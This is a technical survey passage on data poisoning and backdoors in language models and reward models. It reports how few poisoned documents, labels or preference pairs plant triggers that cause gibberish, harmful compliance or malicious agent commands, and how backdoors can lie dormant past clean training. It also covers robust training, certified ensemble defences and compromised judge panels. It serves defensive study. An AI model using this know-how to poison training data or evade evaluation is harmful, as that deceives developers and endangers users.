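Trimming without the penalty never clearly helped. With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty accounted for nearly all the improvement. With 10% flipped, DPO did about equally well with and without the penalty on Stanford Human Preferences, but the penalty worsened results on the other two datasets. With 5% flipped, the penalty gave worse results than no defence. In these tests, ordinary DPO was the best choice for a developer who expects a few per cent of labels to be hostile.

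Choosing K is also difficult. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. When 20% of the labels were flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each trained model with the clean-label policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, they selected K = 0 in eight of nine runs.

### Does a larger model give the attacker more power?

The bounds for trimmed likelihood and Trim-K both get worse as the number of features grows. The online lower bound of order dC and Hoang's theorem about training with robustly combined gradients both show that some dependence on dimension is real, rather than a weakness of the proofs.

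Hoang's proof for the geometric median relies on the fact that this median depends only on the direction of each gradient, so every honest example pulls with a strength of 1. With 1.7 million parameters, these pulls mostly cancel out, and their average is at most about 0.009. The attacker adds examples whose gradient is exactly zero at a model of the attacker's choice. If these make up 1% of the data, they outweigh the combined honest pull, so the median gradient at that model is zero and training that reaches the model will stay there.

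For ordinary linear regression, the attacker can create such examples by drawing realistic inputs and labelling them with the chosen model. Developers fit rewards to comparisons with logistic regression, where an example has zero gradient only if its features are all zero. In preference data, that would be a pair of responses with identical features, which a developer could find and delete. The theorem therefore applies less directly to reward models than to linear regression. An attacker who can only flip labels can't create these pairs.

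The number of features, d, is partly the developer's choice. With 30 features, the 1/d² and 1/d thresholds in Mandal and colleagues' bounds would be about 0.1% and 3%. But a reward based on only 30 features may be unable to represent what raters care about, in which case even a perfect fit to honest labels would be a poor guide to their preferences.

### Linear features and neural language models

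A developer could satisfy the linearity assumption by freezing a trusted language model and training only a final layer on top of it. The proofs would then apply to that layer, although d would typically be in the thousands. Fixed features also lose information. In the experiment on Stanford Human Preferences, 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs had two responses with identical features, so no choice of weights could rank one above the other. This probably happened because the feature extractor read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined.

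Most reward models and policies adjust their features during training, so false labels can change the features as well as the weights. Nika and colleagues know of no robust version of maximum likelihood with guarantees for models beyond the generalised linear kind. When DPO is used to train these models, the effect of flipping a label changes as the model learns, rather than staying constant at βv. The loss may also have no positive curvature, in which case bounds that divide by the curvature don't apply.

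Yang and colleagues tested their method on a neural policy with eight hidden units and a targeted attack on 30% of the labels. Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.115, which fell to 0.106 when the scores were recalculated every 500 steps. The divergence was 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for undefended DPO. Trimming without the penalty again did worse than no defence, at 0.297.

Coverage is easier to check than linearity if the adversary can change only labels. The developer then has the true prompts and responses, and can compare how much their features vary in each direction with how much the features of the trained policy's responses vary. If the policy's responses vary in a direction that the comparisons hardly cover, the developer can buy more comparisons there. If a vendor wrote the responses, the features may be corrupted too, and the developer would need the robust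 covariance estimate before checking coverage.

Experiments on full-size language models measure performance but do not prove worst-case guarantees. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with increasing shares of flipped labels. As the share grew, ordinary DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 50% to 46%, 42% and then 35%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips whose probability depended on the pair, and found ordinary DPO among the methods most affected by flipped labels. Three existing robust variants held up moderately well, and the paper's own method did best.

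A method that handles random flips well may do badly when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. In the tests on Stanford Human Preferences, the variant of DPO that corrects for random flips had the lowest divergence of any method when the flips were random, but the highest when an attacker chose them to push training toward a target policy.

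## How few poisoned examples change a model in experiments

In tests of Trim-K, researchers flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels and measured how much the whole policy changed. An attacker who wants only one behaviour, after one trigger, needs to corrupt much less data. Researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred poisoned examples or fewer, and the number needed often depends little on the amount of honest data.

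### Pretraining on web text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from huge collections of web text, which almost anyone can add to. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

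The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop that hardly changed the result. Larger models are trained on more clean text but also learn more from each example, and these two effects may roughly cancel.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and these models had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Brief training on English answers to German questions removed nearly all of that backdoor.

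In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's code. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. The poisoning did not show up in ordinary capability tests, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

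The attack was much weaker, at 10.5%, when the trigger was a rare string of characters. A single run with that trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, gave 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish, and the effect was far larger. The number of documents needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on the training that follows.

### Fine-tuning, and clean data that helps the attacker

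Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer continues to train a finished model on example responses. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate (the size of each training step) fell by a factor of 16. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards eliminated a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests.

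Clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits if both started as the same model. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users, without the German instruction, answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

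Their explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so nothing ties German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, which makes the name the best predictor of German. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in a small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits, with no second model involved. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the developer adds.

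A developer who checks a vendor's batch by training a model on only that batch could therefore find nothing wrong, then activate the backdoor by mixing in its own clean data.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through evaluation data, because developers often train on material that resembles a benchmark. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 2% to 10% of such data in 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. Training raised the benchmark score every time, which gives developers a reason to keep using the poisoned data. The backdoor worked on at least 82% of inputs containing the trigger, and it still worked after a language model rewrote the poisoned test questions and a filter removed close copies of the originals.

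### Preference labels

Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback could plant a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In 2024, RLHFPoison demonstrated another attack on the reward model. PoisonBench, a benchmark for attacks on preference data, found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the size of the effect (a straight line when one of them is on a logarithmic scale). Pathmanathan and colleagues found that attacks on DPO could succeed with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, and that DPO was more vulnerable than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

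More recent experiments show that the damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs related to safety, then flipped 0.5% of the labels, or about 510, choosing the pairs that seemed most important for learning safety. The safety score of a model with one billion parameters fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary conversation fell only from 89.4 to 89.1. With 5% of labels flipped at random, the safety score was 92.8, so a developer who tests robustness with random flips would learn almost nothing about this attack.

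Attackers can also poison more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone.

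It was only dormant. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the DPO data.

| Refusals poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Compliance with triggered harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22 examples) | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and treat the total, 1.5%, as a single budget. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal budgets do not mean equal numbers of examples. The PPO results don't depend on this comparison. Flipping 5% of the reward model's pairs and poisoning the refusals each had almost no effect alone. The two together worked on the larger models, so an auditor who tested each stage separately would have passed both.

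Clean preference training suppressed the backdoor in these experiments but not in those of Hu and colleagues, although both groups used safety preferences from HH-RLHF. This is probably because those preferences directly discourage compliance with harmful requests but have little to do with computer commands. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which DPO on 10,000 mathematical reasoning examples weakened an attack planted through poisoned reasoning data but left its success rate above 50%.

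### When an attacker needs a large share of the data

An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour everywhere has to overcome the honest data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds preference pairs to force the learner towards a complete target policy. It assumes that rewards are linear or policies are log-linear, and that the attacker can write pairs with any features.

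For RLHF, suppose the attacker wants the reward model's weights to end at a target ω. Training settles there only if the poisoned pairs cancel the pull of the honest ones. Along ω, one poisoned pair can pull with a strength of at most

max x/(1 + e^x) ≈ 0.278

where x is the pair's reward gap under the target weights. A pair with a small gap has little effect in that direction, and the model already fits a pair with a large gap. If 10,000 honest pairs pull against the target with an average strength of 0.1, the attacker must add about 3,600 poisoned pairs. With 100,000 honest pairs, the number is 36,000.

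This doesn't prove that every attack on a whole policy needs a constant share of the data, because an attacker who accepts a range of similar policies might succeed with a smaller share. The general bounds of Nika and colleagues that grow with the honest dataset are upper bounds, so they give a number of poisoned pairs that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Their lower bound, which covers DPO, subtracts the number of honest pairs, so it is vacuous for large datasets.

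Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound for label flips in log-linear DPO. As in their work on Trim-K, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, here at most 2β, where β is the strength of DPO's penalty. To make a target policy the exact result of training, the attacker therefore needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where g is the total gradient of the clean training loss at the target. If β = 1 and g has an average length of 0.05 per pair, the attacker must flip at least 2.5% of the labels, which is 250 out of 10,000 or 2,500 out of 100,000.

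A sharper version of the bound accounts for flips pushing in different directions. If g has length 100 and no two flips have a cosine similarity above 0.2, the attacker needs more than 100 flips, compared with 50 under the simple bound. Each such result rules out only one target policy. The experiments on real preferences were small, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. Yang and colleagues built each target from a known set of flips, so the tests show that their algorithms can recover an attack but don't measure how few flips a real attacker would need.

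A backdoor takes fewer poisoned pairs than these attacks when no honest pair contains the trigger. No honest pair then counteracts the behaviour the trigger activates, so only the penalty on large weights limits it. The formula of Nika and colleagues then gives λw²/0.278 poisoned pairs, where λ is the strength of the penalty and w is the reward gap the attacker wants on triggered prompts. A gap of 5 would make the harmful response win 99% of comparisons, and with λ = 1 the attacker needs about 90 pairs to create it. The number is the same for 10,000 honest pairs or 10 million, provided that the developer doesn't strengthen the penalty as the dataset grows. Language models aren't linear, but this calculation makes the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found less surprising.

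### Why a good average can hide a backdoor

These results are consistent with the theorems that allow a constant fraction of the data to be corrupted. Those theorems bound average error, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

In the earlier example, a trigger appears in one input per million. If the model fails on every triggered input and no others, its failure rate is 0.0001%. But 10,000 clean and honestly graded tests show only that the rate is below 0.030%, a limit 300 times higher. Those tests have a 1% chance of including the trigger, and an evaluator would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce 1,000 failures a day.

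The same is true of reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, total failure on triggered inputs lowers the average by at most 0.000002. Suppose a robust training method guaranteed that its policy's average reward was within 0.01 of the best policy's, which would be far stronger than the bounds of Mandal and colleagues. That guarantee would still allow a loss 5,000 times as large as the one this backdoor causes.

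The average also holds only if triggers keep appearing at the same rate. An attacker who can send prompts, or put text where an agent will read it, can use the trigger in every attempt, so the relevant failure rate for the people they target is 100%.

Many of the theorems also don't apply to backdoors because of their coverage assumptions. For example, the theorem for trimmed maximum likelihood doesn't apply when a feature is active only in the presence of the trigger, because honest data don't vary in that direction. Protection against backdoors has to cover individual outputs, and the lethal dose conjecture also limits how much poison a learner can tolerate at that level.

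### "Less than 1% corrupted"

In each of these experiments, the developer could have said truthfully that less than 1% of the data was corrupted.

| Experiment | Poisoned data | Share of dataset | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | Malicious command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, within 32 attempts |
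| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples | 50–90 examples | 0.05–0.09% | German after the trigger more than 80% of the time |
| Sanderson and colleagues, fine-tuning | 90 examples | 0.4% | Compliance with over 90% of triggered harmful requests, until clean preference training |
| Shi and colleagues, reward model | About 510 chosen flips | 0.5% | Safety score down from 92.3 to 83.1 |

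One per cent of 260 billion tokens would be about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, or 6,000 times as many as they needed to poison a model. Yet randomly flipping 5% of the labels hardly affected the safety score in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. A small percentage of compromised data is therefore informative about safety only when the developer also states how many examples it represents, whether an adversary could have chosen or written them, and which behaviour the developer claims to rule out.

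### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can avoid preference labels on some tasks by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as software tests or an answer key for a mathematics problem. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the others. Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO used this way is essentially robust to preference poisoning, because the training uses no outside preference labels. They note an exception for decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate some of the answers.

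Automatic checks in a later training stage don't remove poison from earlier stages. Hu and colleagues ended their training with GRPO on command-line tasks that a program could verify. The backdoor with the file-path trigger succeeded 91.3% of the time before this stage and 92.7% of the time after it.

Attackers can also target the checks themselves. Whoever writes a false answer key or a weak software test controls the reward on that task every time the model attempts it. Honest mistakes already get through. Wu and colleagues note that Epoch AI, the organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark, had to update its questions after an internal review found errors in some of them.

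A false answer key is less powerful than a false preference label in one respect, because GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model gives. If the model gives the attacker's wrong answer 5% of the time and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, about a third of the groups will contain it. If the model never gives that answer, every sampled answer fails and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. An attacker who has also poisoned the fine-tuning data can make the wrong answer more common. This may be why Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO needed both stages, since a corrupted reward model has little to reward if the policy always refuses.

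A weak check can also reward cheating, and training a model on examples of cheating can affect its behaviour on other tasks. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, with a system prompt instruction to care only about passing. When they mixed in ordinary examples, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

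Shifting the risk from raters to an automated checker can still be worthwhile. A developer can rerun a check, inspect its code and correct it once for every future answer, but can't do any of this with a rater's private judgement. This works only where a program can recognise a good answer. Software can verify that a response about warfarin doesn't recommend ibuprofen, but a person still has to judge whether the rest of the advice is sound.

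## Certificates that count the poisoned examples a model can absorb

To protect the response to a particular prompt, a developer needs a certificate that covers every set of up to k changes to the training data. The main way to get one is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among their outputs. This is similar to the earlier method of partitioning calibration sets for prediction ranges.

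### One model for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into S disjoint parts, trains one model on each, and outputs the answer with the most votes. A hash function computes a number from each example's own content, and that number determines the example's part, so adding or deleting one example affects only one model.

In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, no set of k changes can alter the output as long as

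V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 100 models vote on which painkiller is safe with warfarin. Paracetamol gets 70 votes, ibuprofen gets 20, and other answers get 10. The lead is 50, so k is 24, because 24 changes would leave the vote at 46 to 44 at worst, while a 25th could produce a tie. The proof assumes nothing about the honest data and works for any kind of neural network if training is repeatable. To make it repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

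A change here means adding or deleting one example. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another. The certificate for 24 changes therefore covers only 12 rewritten examples.

If the attacker can only flip labels, the developer can assign examples to parts without using the labels, so each flip affects one model. All the models can also learn general features from the full set of unlabelled examples, which the attacker can't corrupt. The table shows how much this helps on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still classified correctly and certified.

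| Dataset | Attack | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Adding or deleting images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adding or deleting images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adding or deleting images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipping labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More parts allow larger certificates, because the lead can't exceed S, which limits k to about S/2. But each model then has less data. With 3,000 parts, an MNIST model trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, although the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 weakened the models so much that the certificate shrank. The difference between nine changes and 392 suggests that a developer can certify against far more changes by raters who only label responses than by a vendor who also writes them.

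Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) later enlarged these certificates in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by letting the parts overlap. They cut the data into S × d small pieces and give each piece to d of S × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/S of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/S of the models. The certificates can be larger because some of those models may already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing from them. On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and d = 32, the share of test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required 1,600 models instead of 50.

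The rule for certifying a lead also assumes that a single bad example can change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The ordinary rule certifies two flips. If changing any of the eight votes takes at least 30 flips, an attacker needs at least 90 to change three and force a tie, so the new method certifies 89. On CIFAR-10, it certified up to 26.5% more flips with the training data split into ten parts than the ordinary rule did with 1,000 parts. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the available bounds for networks of ordinary width are much looser.

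### From single labels to text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why this undermines certificates for single tokens. Suppose the models have written "You can take" and then choose "paracetamol" by 70 votes to 20. If an attacker can change "can" to "should", the models will vote on the later words in a new context, and the 70 to 20 count no longer applies.

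A certificate for one token is valid only if the attacker can't change any earlier token. The models have to agree on each token before generating the next, and the certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens. If four successive tokens have certificates for 30, 24, 40 and 9 changes, the first three are certified against 24 changes and all four against 9.

A close vote between "can" and "could" would ruin the certificate for all the text after it, even though the choice hardly affects the meaning. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that a harmful output named in advance can't appear. A developer might want stability for a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 grams of a compound, because every detail matters. Validity might be enough for cleaning advice, where the developer could rule out a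 suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia.

Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), bounds the number of changes an attacker needs to make a chosen target token win. Suppose 100 models give 60, 30 and 10 votes to three tokens, and none to the target. Moving 15 votes from the first token to the second ties them at 45, so about 15 changes can alter the output. Making the target win takes more changes, because the target has to overtake every other token.

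The attacker needs the fewest changes if it keeps moving votes from whichever token is in the lead to the target. After 30 changes, the first token has fallen from 60 votes to 30 and the target has risen to 30, level with the second token. The 31st change puts the target ahead. The same votes therefore protect against about twice as many changes if the developer needs only validity.

For each token in a harmful phrase, TPA calculates how many changes would produce it if the response already contained the phrase's earlier tokens. The certificate for the phrase is the smallest of these numbers. This is cautious because an attacker needs every token, so a single unreachable one would block the phrase. The larger weakness is that the certificate covers only the exact wording, so one for "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "add some ammonia to the bleach".

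### Certified budgets for tool calls

Validity is more useful when the developer can list the harmful outputs. Ghitu and Wicker tested it on agents that choose among 150 software tools, and counted every other valid tool call as harmful. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test prompt, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call.

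An ensemble of 500 models can't certify much more than this, so the models must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the prompts. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so about a third of the calls were wrong even without an attack. A certificate guarantees that poisoning within the certified limit won't change a call, whether or not the call is right.

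Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would cut the delay to 0.3 seconds but would not reduce the total computation. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the rest, responses came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

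Narrower models are another way to save computation. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) divided the width of each image classifier by √S, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. With 16 models and 1.28 million training images, training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying 50,000 images took at least five times as long. Developers of language models usually fine-tune an existing model, so they can't easily make each copy narrower.

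### Certified budgets for preference training

The certificates for preference training are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts and used DPO to train three language models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the stability horizon, the average number of tokens at the start of a response that provably can't change. In run-off voting, the two leading tokens go to a second vote, so models that voted for another token can choose between them.

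| Changes to the preference data | Tokens certified by ordinary voting | Tokens certified by run-off voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 |
| 5 | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 |

The eight-token horizon therefore holds only against a single change. Ordinary voting among 20 models can certify against at most nine changes, even when all the models agree. The smallest successful attacks in the poisoning experiments used about 20 examples, more than these certificates can cover.

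Horizons for validity were longer, at 20 to 25 tokens for one change and eight to nine for nine changes. Certifying 100 prompts together raised the nine-change horizon to between 21 and 23 tokens, because an attacker with a single budget can't always corrupt all the prompts at once. But this figure is an average over the batch, and an attacker who targets only one prompt can use the whole budget on it.

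Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning on example responses is substantially more secure than DPO, but their experiments don't isolate the training method. The tool-calling test had 500 parts and a short list of possible answers, while the DPO test had 20 parts and open-ended text. Either difference could produce larger certificates for supervised fine-tuning.

They also tested an actual attack, poisoning 10% of the preference pairs so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after the words "What do you think?" This is far beyond any certified budget, since every part would contain many poisoned pairs. The attack's success rate reached 48.9% for single models but never exceeded 5.7% for the ensembles. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for only 250, which gave the members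 less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

### Counting raters or vendors instead of examples

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a budget counted in examples doesn't account for a source that corrupts everything it supplies. Suppose 1,000 raters label 50 examples each and 5% are hostile. The hostile raters control 2,500 examples, about ten times the largest budget that 500 models can certify.

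A developer could solve this by hashing the rater's identifier instead of the example, so that all of one rater's work goes to the same model. The 50 hostile raters could then spoil at most 50 of the 500 votes, and the developer could certify any output with a lead of at least 101 votes. But each model would learn from only two raters on average, so honest disagreement between raters would shrink the leads.

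Narang and colleagues train one model per source and combine the models' predictions for each token. Under one of their rules, a token's score is the lowest probability any model gives it. If one model gives a harmful token a probability of 60% and another gives it 2%, its score is 2%. The scores are then rescaled to add up to one. They train a single new model on the resulting responses, and it behaves much like the combination but takes far less compute to run. The method has no certificate, and it requires that more sources teach the desired skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

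### The lethal dose conjecture

Better methods might produce larger certificates, but there may be a limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that it depends on how much clean data a learner needs. Suppose the most efficient learner possible needs n clean examples to answer a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of

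N/n

poisoned ones and still answer that input correctly. At that level of poisoning, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example on average. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit would be around 50, ignoring constants.

If the conjecture is true, voting over a partition is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer can divide the data into N/n parts of n examples each and train a model on each part. Most of the models will be right, so the certificate is also proportional to N/n. A larger certificate then requires learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained on altered copies of the images, which roughly doubled the certified budgets on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a dataset of traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

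The conjecture has been proved for three idealised problems. In one, the learner can already sort inputs into groups and only has to learn each group's name. In another, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. This takes at least on the order of m examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning a share of order 1/m of the training data. In the third, the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution. The proofs exclude learners that favour some labels regardless of the data.

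In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi (2022) prove a related result about average error when the attacker knows which input the developer will test. They assume that some rule in a known class labels everything correctly. If an attacker controls a share ε of the training data, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. The attacker therefore succeeds at a share of about 1/d, and learning such a class to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of d clean examples, which matches the conjecture.

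The problem is harder when raters honestly disagree. Suppose raters are evenly split between two responses, and a developer predicts the next rater's choice from the majority of 10,000 labels. Chance rarely produces a lead of more than 200 labels, so an attacker who knows what the next rater will choose can usually make the majority favor the other response by changing about 100 labels. The prediction would then be wrong more than 95% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

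*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomised learner can limit this damage, keeping the additional error to about √(dε), and that no learner can do much better. In the example, d is 1 and ε is 1%, so the additional error would be about ten percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An ensemble with fixed seeds lacks this protection, but it would probably have only a small lead on such a close question, so its certificate would cover few or no poisoned examples.

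The conjecture fits the finding that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. In the memorisation problem, N/m is the number of times the input appears in the clean data. If only 20 clean examples concern a topic and the rest of the data don't help, about 20 poisoned examples should be enough, however large the dataset is. In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

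Those experiments attacked ordinary training, not the best possible defence, so they don't test the conjecture. A learner that ignored the trigger could use all the clean examples that lack it, which would make n small and the tolerable dose large. Ordinary networks may instead become more sensitive to the trigger as they train. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model with a single artificial neuron. In that model, if the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong when the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong when the model learns its own features.

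### Certified outputs can still be unsafe

A certificate may protect a harmful output. If honest examples led 95 of 100 models to recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and the other five recommended paracetamol, the certificate would protect the bad advice against 44 changes.

Strong certificates can also reflect unhelpful responses. When Ghitu and Wicker had models vote on phrases of five tokens, later phrases were often harder to change than earlier ones because the models were giving the same standard refusals. Splitting the data into more parts made this worse, since each model had less training data.

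Each certificate also covers only one exact prompt, so it no longer applies once a trigger is added. But a developer can count the votes on each prompt as it arrives, with or without a trigger. If attackers made at most k changes to the training data and the lead is at least 2k + 1, clean data would have produced the same output. If the lead is smaller, the system could flag the output for a person to check. As Wang and Feizi note, counting votes this way protects against a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't also mislead models trained on clean data.

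The vote can fail to protect against poison in the pretraining data. Ghitu and Wicker partition only the data used after pretraining, so all their models start from the same pretrained model, and a backdoor in it could change every vote at once. Partitioning the pretraining data too would rarely be practical. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues were divided among 500 models, each would get 520 million, less than a tenth of what their smallest model received.

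## Panels of evaluators with some members compromised

Voting can protect test results, much as ensembles protect a model's outputs. Several human or AI judges grade each response, and their majority verdict or combined score becomes the result. Panels usually have between three and 15 members, so a few hostile ones can greatly affect the result.

### The chance of a hostile majority

Suppose 20% of a large pool of judges are hostile and the evaluator draws five at random for each response. The hostile judges decide the verdict if they hold at least three of the five seats. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five hostile judges add up to

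10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

where 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which seats are hostile. On a panel of 15 they need eight seats, and the same calculation gives 0.4%. Over 10,000 tests, hostile judges would control about 579 verdicts with panels of five and 42 with panels of 15.

Honest judges' mistakes add to the harm done by hostile ones. If each judge has a 20% chance of being hostile and always voting for the wrong verdict, and honest judges are wrong 10% of the time, each vote has a 28% chance of being wrong, and a panel of 15 is wrong 3.4% of the time. A larger panel would be wrong less often. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided that each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently.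 It also gives a guarantee that doesn't require independence. If more than half the judges give the same verdict on every permitted variation of an input, no such variation can change the majority's verdict. To rely on this guarantee, the evaluator has to know that such a majority exists.

Judges drawn at random from a pool aren't independent if they share a weakness. Suppose a panel of 15 has three judges from each of five vendors, and each vendor independently has a 20% chance of being compromised. Hostile judges hold a majority if at least three vendors are compromised, which happens 5.8% of the time, the same rate as for a panel of five independent judges. If all 15 judges run on one base model with the same 20% chance of being compromised, the attacker controls every vote 20% of the time.

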